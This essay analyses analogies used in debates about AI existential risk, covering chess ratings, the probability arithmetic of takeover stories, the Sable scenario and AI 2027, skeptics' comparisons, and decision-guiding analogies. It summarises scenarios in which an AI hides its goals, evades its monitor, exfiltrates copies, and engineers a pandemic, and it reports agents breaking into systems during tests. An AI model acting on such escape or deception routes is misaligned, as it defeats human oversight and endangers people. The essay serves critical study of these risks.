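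Someone else suggested that engineered bacteria would work instead, but wouldn't explain how, because publishing the explanation might be dangerous. A sceptic joked that he knew how to stop any engineered bacteria, but wouldn't explain how either. His point is fair, since readers can't give much weight to a plan they aren't allowed to examine. But there are good reasons not to publish such plans, and a third commenter suggested a sensible compromise of showing them privately to expert sceptics whom both sides trust.

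### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky has a separate argument that doesn't rely on any particular takeover plan, so showing that a plan would fail doesn't refute it. Nobody can predict exactly where a much stronger chess player will move, since anyone who could would play equally well, but it is easy to predict that the stronger player will win. A description of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that superintelligences would crush us as easily as chess programs crush the best human players.

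In chess the prediction is very well supported. Players' ratings come from their past results, and a player rated $R_A$ who meets one rated $R_B$ can expect a score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. This is the same kind of formula that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents. At a time when Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, had a rating of 2853, one estimate put the program Stockfish 14 at 3549. Carlsen could therefore expect about 1.8 points from a hundred games. (The figure is rough, because Stockfish plays mostly against other programs.) Skill can also grow very fast. According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish easily in 2017 after less than 24 hours of training, without learning from any human games.

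The same essay concludes that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". In noughts and crosses, a careful ten-year-old can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. A grandmaster left with only a king will lose to a competent beginner who still has a queen. Skill decides chess games between equal forces because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and neither has to wait for anything except the other's move.

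Some parts of a takeover would be less like that. As titotal observes, an AI learning Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, whereas an accurate simulation of molecules can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer, and experimenters have to order parts, prepare samples and find out what went wrong last time. Thinking can replace some of this work. One LessWrong commenter imagined 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but limited computing power and practically no experiments. The commenter gave them perhaps a 40% chance of inventing the nanotechnology, well below the confidence one can have in Stockfish, and expected a superintelligence to be more capable still.

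People would also start with nearly all the money, land and weapons, which is a bigger advantage than an extra queen. But people, unlike chess pieces, can change sides, and a clever AI could persuade, pay or deceive some of them. It might also find moves that nobody knew were possible. So it isn't obvious whether skill counts for more or less in the world than on a chessboard.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a more everyday version. The reviewer, a parent, finds it very easy to defeat the plans of small children, who don't realise that their parents can text each other or that a pool of superglue on the floor is a clue. Plans to trap a superintelligence seem to her like a cookie raid by five-year-olds. The analogy captures how it feels to be outwitted by someone who knows things you haven't thought of. But parents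 also own the house, control the money and can pick a five-year-old up. To isolate the effect of intelligence, we would have to imagine a brilliant parent who is locked in a room and depends on the children for food. She might well talk her way out, but the contest would be closer.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to point out how easily a modern army would defeat one from the 1800s. The modern army would win mainly because of its weapons, which took generations of research and industry to produce. The comparison is good evidence that better technology wins wars, but it doesn't show how fast an AI could get that technology. Lawfare's review of their book also lists questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

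### The arithmetic of detail

A detailed story is easier to picture than the bare claim that an AI could win, but it is also less likely to come true. Suppose that a takeover story has five steps, and that each has a probability of 0.8 if the earlier ones have succeeded. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) The whole story then has a probability of

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

even though every step is likely. Anyone who finds the story convincing because each step seems plausible is making a mistake.

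Someone who fears a takeover can reply that the AI needs only one story to work. With three such routes, if they are independent, the probability that at least one works is

$$1-(1-0.33)^3 \approx 0.70$$

This also answers the question about the boilers. Showing that one of the three routes is impossible lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.55. If there were twenty good routes, ruling one out would barely change the probability, which is presumably what the commenter who stayed at 56.4% thought. But the case would then depend on the other nineteen, and someone should check a few of them.

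The routes to takeover are probably not independent, because the stories tend to begin the same way. The AI must have a goal that conflicts with what people want, hide it from its developers and get out of their control. If any one of these doesn't happen, all the routes fail.

| How the stories are related | Probability that at least one works |
|---|---|
| One story | 0.33 |
| Three stories with every step in common | 0.33 |
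| Three stories with the first four steps in common | 0.41 |
| Three stories with the first three steps in common | 0.49 |
| Three independent stories | 0.70 |

When the stories share their first three steps, even a hundred different endings can't raise the probability above $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. A failed attempt could also alert people and make the remaining routes harder. Inventing more ways for an escaped AI to win is therefore less useful than finding out whether it could escape unnoticed.

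The same arithmetic applies to a detailed, comforting story in which developers notice the problem and fix it, because that story also has many steps that could go wrong. In his review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants that it is reasonable to object to AI doomsday arguments because they rely on long chains of assumptions. But he thinks it is hard to choose probabilities that give less than a 5% to 10% chance of the full nightmare scenario within a decade. His own overall estimate of catastrophe was below 25%.

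### Sable and AI 2027

The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is one long takeover story. A fictional company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on hard mathematics problems with far more computing power than usual. Sable starts to think about escape in terms that the system monitoring it doesn't recognise. It gets copies of itself out of the company, gathers money, computers and human helpers, and secretly causes a pandemic that makes people rely on AI for cures. When it no longer needs people, it lets them die or kills them.

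In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration and say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They say that they chose the scenario because it is "plausible and easy to write", and that every detail in a story about the future is a chance for it to be wrong. They add that some readers find the danger more real when they picture a particular path. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* they explain that they made events slow and easy to follow because a sudden leap to superintelligence would have sounded less plausible, although they think one could happen.

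So Sable isn't meant to set a lower bound, and it would be unfair to reject the book because one plot twist seems far-fetched. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that almost all paths lead to the same end, which is a much stronger claim. They say that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, but that they had no room for them. Even a hundred would show only that an author can think of many bad endings, unless somebody estimated how likely the shared opening was. They invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. The exercise is useful, but failing to write a convincing story doesn't show that disaster is likely, since any single detailed story is improbable.

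Several of Sable's details make its escape easier. Alexander calls the technique that suddenly makes it much cleverer a "deus ex machina". He complains that it shifts the story from many competing AIs that improve over years to a single AI that turns dangerous all at once. Clara Collier makes a similar criticism in *More Was Possible* (2025), and notes that tiny machines "with the strength of diamond" have returned too. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on such a rapid rise, but she doesn't see how disaster could be so certain without one. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a note on a video version of the story, Sable can reason in raw numbers instead of human language, which the leading models of the time did not do. Developers can read a model's reasoning much more easily when it is in English.

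In *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and their colleagues in April 2025, an AI gradually becomes misaligned while its developers are testing it, and nobody corrects the problem. The company releases it for ordinary commercial reasons, and people hand over more and more of the economy because that makes business sense. Alexander finds this more believable than Sable's story, though as a co-author he is not a neutral judge. The difference matters for policy. As Collier observes, *AI 2027* predicts that several AIs will become more capable and more power-seeking over a period of years, which would give humans many chances to catch them. If Sable's story is closer to the truth, there may be no such chances.

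*AI 2027* also gives dates, so it can be graded like any forecast. In February 2026 its authors graded its predictions for 2025. Nobody can do this for the Sable story, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when it happens. They set it close to the present mainly because that was easier to write.

A grade for 2025 mostly covers the early part of the story, such as how fast AI improves and what companies do with it. In the invented example, if the first two of five steps come true, the probability of the whole story rises from 0.33 to 0.51, but the last three steps are as uncertain as before. The incidents of July 2026, in which AI agents broke into computer systems outside their tests, make some early steps of such stories easier to believe. But they don't show that an AI could hold out against people who knew about it and were determined to shut it down.

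## Skeptics' comparisons: calculator, electricity, printing press and parrot

People who doubt that AI will try to overthrow anyone also use comparisons, which need the same tests as Sable and the chimpanzee but have mostly not been given them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observe that the media cover skeptical arguments extensively but academics have rarely examined them rigorously.

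### Tools that do what we built them to do

A pocket calculator does long division better than any human and is harmless, which proves that a machine can outperform us at an intellectual task without being dangerous. Hardly anyone who worries about AI denies this. They worry about systems that are good at many things, including planning and persuasion.

The comparison with tools is usually meant to show more than this. As Wiblin put it, the tools we have made do what we designed them to do and have never spun out of control, so it is strange to expect AI to be different. This argument relies on the record of past tools. Cotra replied that nobody writes a trained network's behaviour line by line, which means that AI lacks the feature that explains that record. Even some prominent skeptics accept this. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) dismiss talk of superintelligence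 as a myth, but they also write that the inner workings of language models are often obscure and that getting the models to work well resembles "alchemy". A network carries out every multiplication exactly as programmed, but the comparison with a calculator is reassuring only if the network's behaviour is as predictable as a calculator's.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more careful comparison in 2012. Google Maps works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky suggested that a very capable AI could work the same way, by calculating which action would best serve some purpose and reporting the answer without acting on it. This is heuristic use, and it suggests a real safety measure. Cotra's point about training weakens the suggestion, since a badly trained adviser could give bad advice, but doesn't refute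 it. However, the comparison poorly predicted what companies would build. They now sell *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks themselves, because customers often want the work done for them.

A reader answered Barnett's complaint about Google Maps by pointing out that lots of people do think of AI as a tool. Some of them are very well informed, including the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" in *AI as Normal Technology*. They mean that people and organisations can keep control of what they allow AI to do, not that programmers specify everything it does. They rely on a comparison with electricity.

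### Electricity and the slow spread of technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" technology, but they also count electricity and the internet as normal, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant. They say the phrase "AI is normal technology" describes current AI, predicts the foreseeable future and recommends how to treat AI. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades.

The history behind this is solid. As DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, recounts, the electric dynamo dates from the 1870s, but the economic historian Paul David found that American factories took nearly half a century to reorganise themselves around it. According to the IMF (2025), steam raised productivity slowly for a similar reason, and also because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. If an industry makes up a share $s$ of the economy and its productivity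 grows at a rate $g$ while nothing else changes, the whole economy's productivity grows at only about

$$s \times g$$

With invented figures of 2% for $s$ and 10% a year for $g$, that is 0.2% a year, which few people would notice.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the spread of a technology into four stages. The last column below gives his examples for AI.

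| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Method or capability | The dynamo and the electric motor | Large language models |
| Product | Motors that a factory can buy | A code editor with AI built in |
| Early adoption | One big motor replaces the steam engine and turns the same shafts | Individuals make simple apps |
| Adaptation | Each machine has its own motor, and owners lay out the factory afresh | Extreme personalisation |

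Power companies had to run wires to every building, whereas AI arrives over existing internet connections. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that this removes one bottleneck and probably speeds up adoption slightly. But people who have access to a technology may not use it, or may not use it for anything important. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

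These figures fit the prediction, but they come from 2025 or earlier, and a record that short can't confirm a forecast about decades. People who think AI is spreading unusually fast often point out that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these were curious people trying something they had heard a lot about, and that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. A year later ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI feels faster than the early internet because people no longer wait years for a cheap computer and a good connection. Each new capability reaches everyone at once, so everyone has to decide whether to use it, and they usually decide not to.

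People can also use AI without benefiting much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the tasks AI can do, so the remaining delays have other causes, such as regulation. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. In law and scientific research, they add, competition can cancel out the gains. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write more, each side has more to read and neither is closer to winning. Speeding up one step does little good when the rest of the work stays the same, as in factories that attached an electric motor to their old shafts.

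Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. They replied that human ability includes the tools people use, and that enormous amounts of calculation don't help much with forecasting, as they do with chess, because most of the error left after a good team has used the available data is due to chance. Researchers can test both predictions by having AI compete with trained people.

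### What adoption figures leave out

None of these adoption figures shows that an AI system will stay under control. Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that one can accept either without the other. The economic argument is about how long organisations take to change. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that doing so doesn't seem especially hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. The history of the dynamo supports the first argument but has almost no bearing on the second, because a dynamo cannot try to escape human control.

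Narayanan and Kapoor connect the two arguments by claiming that AI's benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", which would give society time to respond. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The attack did not depend on any business reorganising its work.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that running agents on machines with a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and that better isolation is an ordinary engineering job. But slow adoption doesn't protect against a risk that can arise during testing, before customers use the system.

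In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens objects to an earlier step in the comparison, the inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its impacts arrive gradually. In her view this doesn't follow, since water that warms gradually still boils. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* takes Narayanan to be describing steady progress over a few decades towards systems that could replace people in much of what they do, and suggests that "normal" is the wrong word for that.

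Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future with far more advanced AI and say they don't know what comes after it, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted computers. They also concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Within those limits, the history of electricity is evidence about the speed of economic change. Using it to argue that a superintelligence would be safe goes further than the analogy's own proponents do.

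### Printing presses, markets and library catalogues

Other skeptics think electricity is the wrong comparison. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues expect AI's effects to differ markedly from those of steam or electricity. They compare large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy, all of which help people use information that other people have gathered.

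The comparison rests on the fact that market prices and language models both compress information. The price of tin reflects the circumstances of thousands of mines and factories, and a buyer can act on it without knowing anything about them. The price also leaves out a lot, including any pollution that nobody has to pay for. A language model likewise compresses an enormous amount of human writing and loses some of it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing indirectly on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Shalizi (2025), one of the four who made the comparison, calls language models "a new form of information retrieval" rather than minds.

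This heuristic is productive partly because it suggests that a model trained to do well on average will do worst in rare or new situations, which researchers can check. It also draws attention to who gains from a simplification. Farrell and Shalizi recount how merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to sell the lot at the higher grade, and farmers had trouble explaining how a technical-looking system was cheating them. People whom an AI system sorts into categories may be in the same position.

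Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues also use the comparison to reject the forecast that large models will become intelligent agents as they get bigger. They argue that the two are fundamentally different, and that large models are no more like agents than library card catalogues were. Farrell and Shalizi later called it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

Whether a language model is an agent matters less once somebody connects it to a computer. The model produces text, some of which is commands. Another program carries out each command and adds the result to what the model reads next, and the cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times. Unlike a card catalogue, a model connected in this way can write and test software, and in July 2026 models working like this attacked the company Hugging Face. Such systems may still lack what Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues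 consider essential to agents, such as the ability to devise novel goals, but Hugging Face needed to defend itself whether or not they did.

Farrell and Shalizi have a better argument, which doesn't depend on the comparison with libraries. Training optimises a model's parameters, but it doesn't follow that the finished model optimises anything. They cite research by Hägele and colleagues (2026), which found that models become "hot messes" as they reason for longer. If that holds for future systems, we should expect accidents from muddled behaviour more than the patient pursuit of a bad goal. But a muddled agent with access to a computer could still do serious damage.

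Comparing AI to social technologies isn't very comforting, because markets and bureaucracies have done enormous harm without having intentions. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Cotra, who is much more worried about AI than they are, has also compared it to a corporation, which consists of people but often pursues ends that aren't a simple average of theirs.

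Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle become an intelligent agent, since human brains do this, but their claim, made in March 2025, covers only large models at that time and in the immediate future. The comparison still helps explain where a model's knowledge comes from, but it assumes that what developers build around the model won't change much, and that has already changed.

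### Parrots, meaning and mathematics

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) The paper discusses problems with ever larger language models, including energy use, prejudice in the training text, and the risk that fluent output would fool people. They argued that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how often those words occur together, "without any reference to meaning". The parrot illustrates the risk of being fooled well. A parrot that says "good morning" isn't greeting anyone, even if the listener hears a greeting, and in the same way a reader who finds advice in a model's output may be supplying the good sense himself.

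The argument about meaning appeared a year earlier in Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In its thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages by undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and then impersonates one of them. It does well at small talk, but when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected words with things. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning.

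Bender and Koller use the octopus story to make one claim about meaning and one about capability. The first is that text alone can't connect words to the world. The second is that a system without that connection will fail at new tasks that seem to need it. They tested the second claim on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which gave useless advice about the bear and couldn't reliably complete the sentence "Three plus five equals".

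The first claim is still open, and philosophers disagree about what would settle it. Its premise fits current systems less well than it fitted GPT-2, because developers now also train models on images and reward them when their code runs or their answers are correct. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues similarly say that large models have "no conception of truth and falsity".

The second claim has fared badly. Later language models do such sums easily, and they have gone on to much harder mathematics.

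A parrot could pass a test by repeating answers it had already heard, so new problems are better evidence of whether a model can do more than repeat. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, sets six new problems every year. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of that year's problems, and that the contest's graders had given it enough points for a gold medal. The model's proofs can be correct even if it didn't understand them.

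Someone who accepts these results can still insist that the systems understand nothing. But then the tasks didn't require understanding, just as a chess program can beat people without knowing what losing feels like. A lack of understanding is therefore no reason to expect AI to fail at other tasks, including dangerous ones.

High scores can still exaggerate what a system can do in practice. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which examines Narayanan and Kapoor's views, points out that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less likely it is to resemble complicated professional work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions from human researchers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both sets of results. That is a serious shortcoming, but the comparison with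 a parrot doesn't explain why the agents could do the engineering.

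## Comparisons that tell us how to act under uncertainty

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI while researchers still disagree about what AI agents will be able to do. People often use decision-guiding analogies to argue about what those decisions should be.

### An appeal to consistency

The philosopher Trudy Govier (1989) distinguishes two kinds of analogy in *Analogies and Missing Premises*. An *inductive* analogy uses a real case to make a prediction. For instance, some people argue that citizens can abolish war because citizens abolished slavery. Their argument fails if campaigners did little to end slavery. An *a priori* analogy can use an invented case, and it leads to a decision about how to treat something. Govier's example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's story of a violinist who can survive only while connected to another person's body. Thomson argued that if that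 person has no duty to stay connected, a pregnant woman has no duty to sustain a fetus, even if the fetus is a person.

Decision-guiding analogies about AI mostly take the a priori form:

1. In case A, we agree that we should do X.
2. We should do it because A has features F.
3. AI has F as well.
4. So we should do X about AI.

The argument is an appeal to consistency, not a prediction about AI. Someone who accepts the first three steps but rejects the fourth has to point to a difference that matters. Case A can be imaginary without weakening the argument, although being imaginary was a good objection to using dragons as evidence. Step 3 still depends on facts, because whether AI has F is often an empirical question. The philosopher Marcello Guarini similarly noted, in a commentary on Govier, that some of these analogies have a strong empirical side.

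Govier resists turning step 2 into a rule that we should do X whenever F is present, partly because such a rule is often harder to believe than the conclusion. For example, "Never accept a 10% chance of death" is a bad rule, since a very sick patient may sensibly agree to an operation that dangerous. You can refuse to board a plane with the same odds without believing the rule. But if you use the plane to argue about AI, you need to explain why AI is more like the flight than the operation.

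### A message from the aliens

In a 2014 article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined a superior alien civilisation telling us that it will arrive in a few decades. The article argued that we would hardly tell the aliens to call when they get here and that we'll leave the lights on. Yet it said this was more or less how we were responding to AI, because there was little serious research on the risks outside a few non-profit institutes. Time describes a 2019 version by Russell in which the aliens are 30 to 50 years away and get an out-of-office reply.

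The aliens are a misleading picture of AI minds, but this argument doesn't need an accurate one. We should prepare for the aliens because their arrival would matter enormously, preparation takes a long time and thinking about it requires little effort. Russell (2023) made the same case without aliens in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, telling a US Senate forum that it is far better to prepare now and have time to spare than to prepare too late.

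But in this comparison the aliens have said they are coming and we can't stop them, whereas people decide whether to build more powerful AI. The comparison therefore supports preparing for such systems but doesn't help us decide whether to build them. It is also vague about what we should do. Hawking and his co-authors asked only that everyone consider what they could do now to improve the chances of a good outcome. By the time of Russell's statement, the UK had an AI Safety Institute, so "leave the lights on" was already a less fair description of the response.

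### The aircraft and the survey behind it

In their New York Times essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) ask whether you would board a plane if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone. They write that AI companies are "caught in a race to put all of humanity on that plane". They base the comparison on a 2022 survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". They say half of those surveyed put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more.

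The research group AI Impacts ran the survey, which went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). They didn't have to work for a leading company, and its questions were about future systems, which they had not built. In that respect they were more like aeronautical researchers guessing about planes in general than like the engineers of a finished plane.

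The 10% is the median probability respondents gave that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median of only 5% for a broader question, about future AI advances causing the same outcome. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined.

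Of the survey's 738 respondents, 162 reportedly answered the question that produced the 10%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey shows most questions to a randomly chosen fraction of respondents so that it can include more questions. A random group of 162 is still a fair sample of the 738, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points on the share who said 10% or more.

The 2023 survey, the most recent with results in the FAQ, was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. It asked in three ways how likely extinction or similar disempowerment was, and the median answers were 5%, 5% and 10%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad, so "half the engineers" is near the top of the range.

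Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who declined to take part, suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys may attract junior people and those keen to be heard. A related suspicion is that worried researchers drive the results. AI Impacts replies that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5%. That agreement doesn't show that any of the respondents are good forecasters.

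Giansiracusa (2023) objected that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, whereas the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers". AI Impacts says that people should treat the answers as rough estimates, and that they are often a better reason for urgent further analysis than for acting on the exact figures. The objection is serious if the 10% is meant as a measurement. But most passengers also wouldn't board a plane if its engineers said they had no idea how to estimate the chance of a crash, so the comparison doesn't need the 10% if the people who understand AI best can't vouch for its safety.

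A bigger weakness is that a passenger who refuses to board loses very little, while the same researchers saw large possible benefits in AI. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that in 2022 they gave, on average, a 24% chance to extremely good long-run outcomes and 14% to extremely bad ones. AI may therefore be more like the dangerous operation, which the patient accepts because it might cure them. But a surgeon has to ask the patient first, and a passenger can choose not to fly. Most of humanity has no say in whether companies build powerful AI, which makes the AI case worse than the aircraft in this respect.

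Harari and colleagues want AI companies to move at whatever speed allows us to get this right. That is milder than refusing to fly, and more like keeping the plane at the gate until the engineers are satisfied.

### Mars and the first jets

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought both problems were too far off for anyone to do useful work on them. Ng's comparison leaves out another reason why it is sensible to ignore overpopulation on Mars. It would come on slowly, long after the first landing, and the settlers would see it happening. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that AI is more like a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe when they arrive, which the settlers would need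 to work out before they landed.

Thinking about Mars can't settle how far off advanced AI is, and the estimates have changed. Researchers in the 2023 survey collectively gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous year's estimate.

In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for patience by comparing AI to aircraft. He likened calls to urgently work out how to control superhuman AI to a demand in 1925 for urgent work on controlling jets that could carry hundreds of passengers across the Atlantic. Nobody had built a turbojet by then, and jets later became very safe through decades of careful engineering.

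The history of the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, mostly supports him. It entered service in 1952, and two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing all 56 people on board. Investigators put a Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin until the fuselage burst. They traced the problem to metal fatigue, and engineers designed later airliners accordingly. It is hard to see how anyone in 1925 could have solved this problem in advance. But engineers could learn from the crashes because the crashes left people alive to investigate them and because a fuselage doesn't behave differently when it is being tested, and either condition might fail with AI.

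### Can developers learn from AI's failures?

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize draw the same lesson from cars and electricity as well as planes. They are responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who divide AI development into a time before AI can defeat us and a time after, and argue that ideas developers can test only in the first period have to work on the first try in the second.

Mechanize replies that AI will pass through a long intermediate stage, and supports this by imagining that people are genetically engineered to be cleverer over many generations. The enhanced people would eventually be able to defeat everyone else easily, but we would have many chances to observe problems and adjust before then. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a dangerous end point leaves only one try. But the comparison assumes a lot of time, since a human generation lasts more than 20 years, whereas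 AI companies often release new models within months of the previous ones.

Learning from failure works when people survive the failure, notice it, have time to fix it and can apply the fix to the next version. Cars and planes meet all four conditions. Current AI models meet the first easily and the others to some extent, but people disagree about whether more powerful systems will meet all four.

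The historian Yuval Noah Harari accepts that people also feared steam engines and aeroplanes and that "in the end it was okay" (Fortune, 2023). But with AI, he said, "in the end is not good enough", because the Industrial Revolution took a century or more of terrible mistakes to get right, and we might not survive such mistakes this time. He counts imperialism, communism and Nazism among those mistakes. That is a stretch, since the steam engine didn't cause Nazism in the way that metal fatigue caused the Comet crashes, but his point about survival doesn't depend on those examples.

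Both sides of this argument cite aviation. Russell cites it, along with nuclear power and medicines, as an industry whose developers must show that their products are safe before release. LeCun and Mechanize cite it as one that learned from accidents. Aviation has done both, and each method depended on the other, because crashes taught regulators much of what they now check before a plane can fly. Aviation is therefore a poor argument for relying on either method alone.

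### The five cases side by side

| | Aliens | Doubtful aircraft | Mars | Early jets | Cars, planes and electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | Unknown, but arrival is certain | 10%, according to half the engineers | Practically none for now | High at first, then falling | Some accidents are certain |
| Size and reversibility of the loss | Possibly everyone, forever | Everyone on board, forever | Settlers could correct it gradually | One aircraft at a time | One accident at a time |
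| Cost of acting now | Some research | A missed flight | Wasted effort | Wasted effort | Slower progress |
| Chance to learn from failures | Perhaps none | None for the passengers | Plenty | After each crash | After each accident |
| Benefits forgone by acting | None | One trip | Other useful work | Faster travel, if caution delays it | Transport and power, if caution delays them |
| Who consents | Nobody | Each passenger | The settlers | Passengers, but not people below | Users, but not bystanders |

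Most of the rows fit into a simple calculation. Let $p$ be the probability of a disaster, $L$ the loss it would cause and $C$ the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking if

$$p \times L > C$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%, $L$ is 1,000 and $C$ is 20 (all invented numbers). The expected loss is 100, much more than $C$, so the precaution is well worth taking. Each of the other rows below changes one assumption.

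| Assumption | Expected loss avoided | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 20 | Yes |
| The precaution works only half the time | 50 | 20 | Yes |
| The precaution also gives up benefits worth 150 | 100 | 170 | No |
| The disaster is remote, so $p$ is 0.1% | 1 | 20 | No |
| Developers would catch and fix nine in ten of the dangerous faults anyway | 10 | 20 | No |

The alien and aircraft analogies leave out the second and third rows. Staying off a plane is sure to work and requires little sacrifice, but slowing AI down might fail and could delay cures for diseases. Ng's comparison assumes the fourth row and overlooks small precautions. Even at a 0.1% risk, a precaution that caused a loss of 0.5 would be worth taking, and a little early research might require no more than that. LeCun and the Mechanize authors assume something like the last row. If developers would catch only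 half the faults, the precaution would avoid an expected loss of 50 and be worthwhile again.

We have to estimate the probabilities, however bad extinction would be. If $L$ outweighed everything else, even a tiny probability of extinction would justify any precaution, including contradictory ones. It would justify delaying AI, and also not delaying it, since delay might leave us without a defence against some other catastrophe. The calculation also leaves out consent, so it can favour a gamble that most of the people at risk would refuse.

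### The same worry, a different remedy

Harari and colleagues also point out that biotech labs can't release new viruses to impress their shareholders. The principle that a company shouldn't be free to impose a catastrophic risk on everyone else seems to apply to AI too. But the measures that work for viruses may not work for AI.

David Manheim argued in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024) that the differences between the two risks matter more than the similarities. A pathogen attacks bodies, which change little and which doctors have studied for centuries. AI could also do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, markets and politics, whose weaknesses people understand much less well. Health services already have partial defences against epidemics.

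Laboratories handle dangerous microbes at one of four biosafety levels, with stricter containment for more dangerous microbes, and Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on this system. It works for microbes because experts can usually judge how a known microbe spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists, and because a laboratory can keep the microbe in a sealed room. But AI developers may not know what a new model can do until they have trained and tested it, and they can't isolate it in the same way if they want customers to use it.

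Stricter safeguards for more dangerous systems still make sense for AI, but developers need other ways to provide them. During testing, they could limit what a model can connect to. After release, they would have to rely on measures that no virus laboratory uses, such as monitoring what customers ask the model to do.

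## Shifts between illustration and evidence

The comparison with a doubtful aircraft works as an appeal to consistency even if its 10% is a rough guess. But a speaker could also cite the 10% as a measurement of the danger, and return to the appeal to consistency only when somebody questions the survey. The audience would then remember the 10% even though the speaker never defended it.

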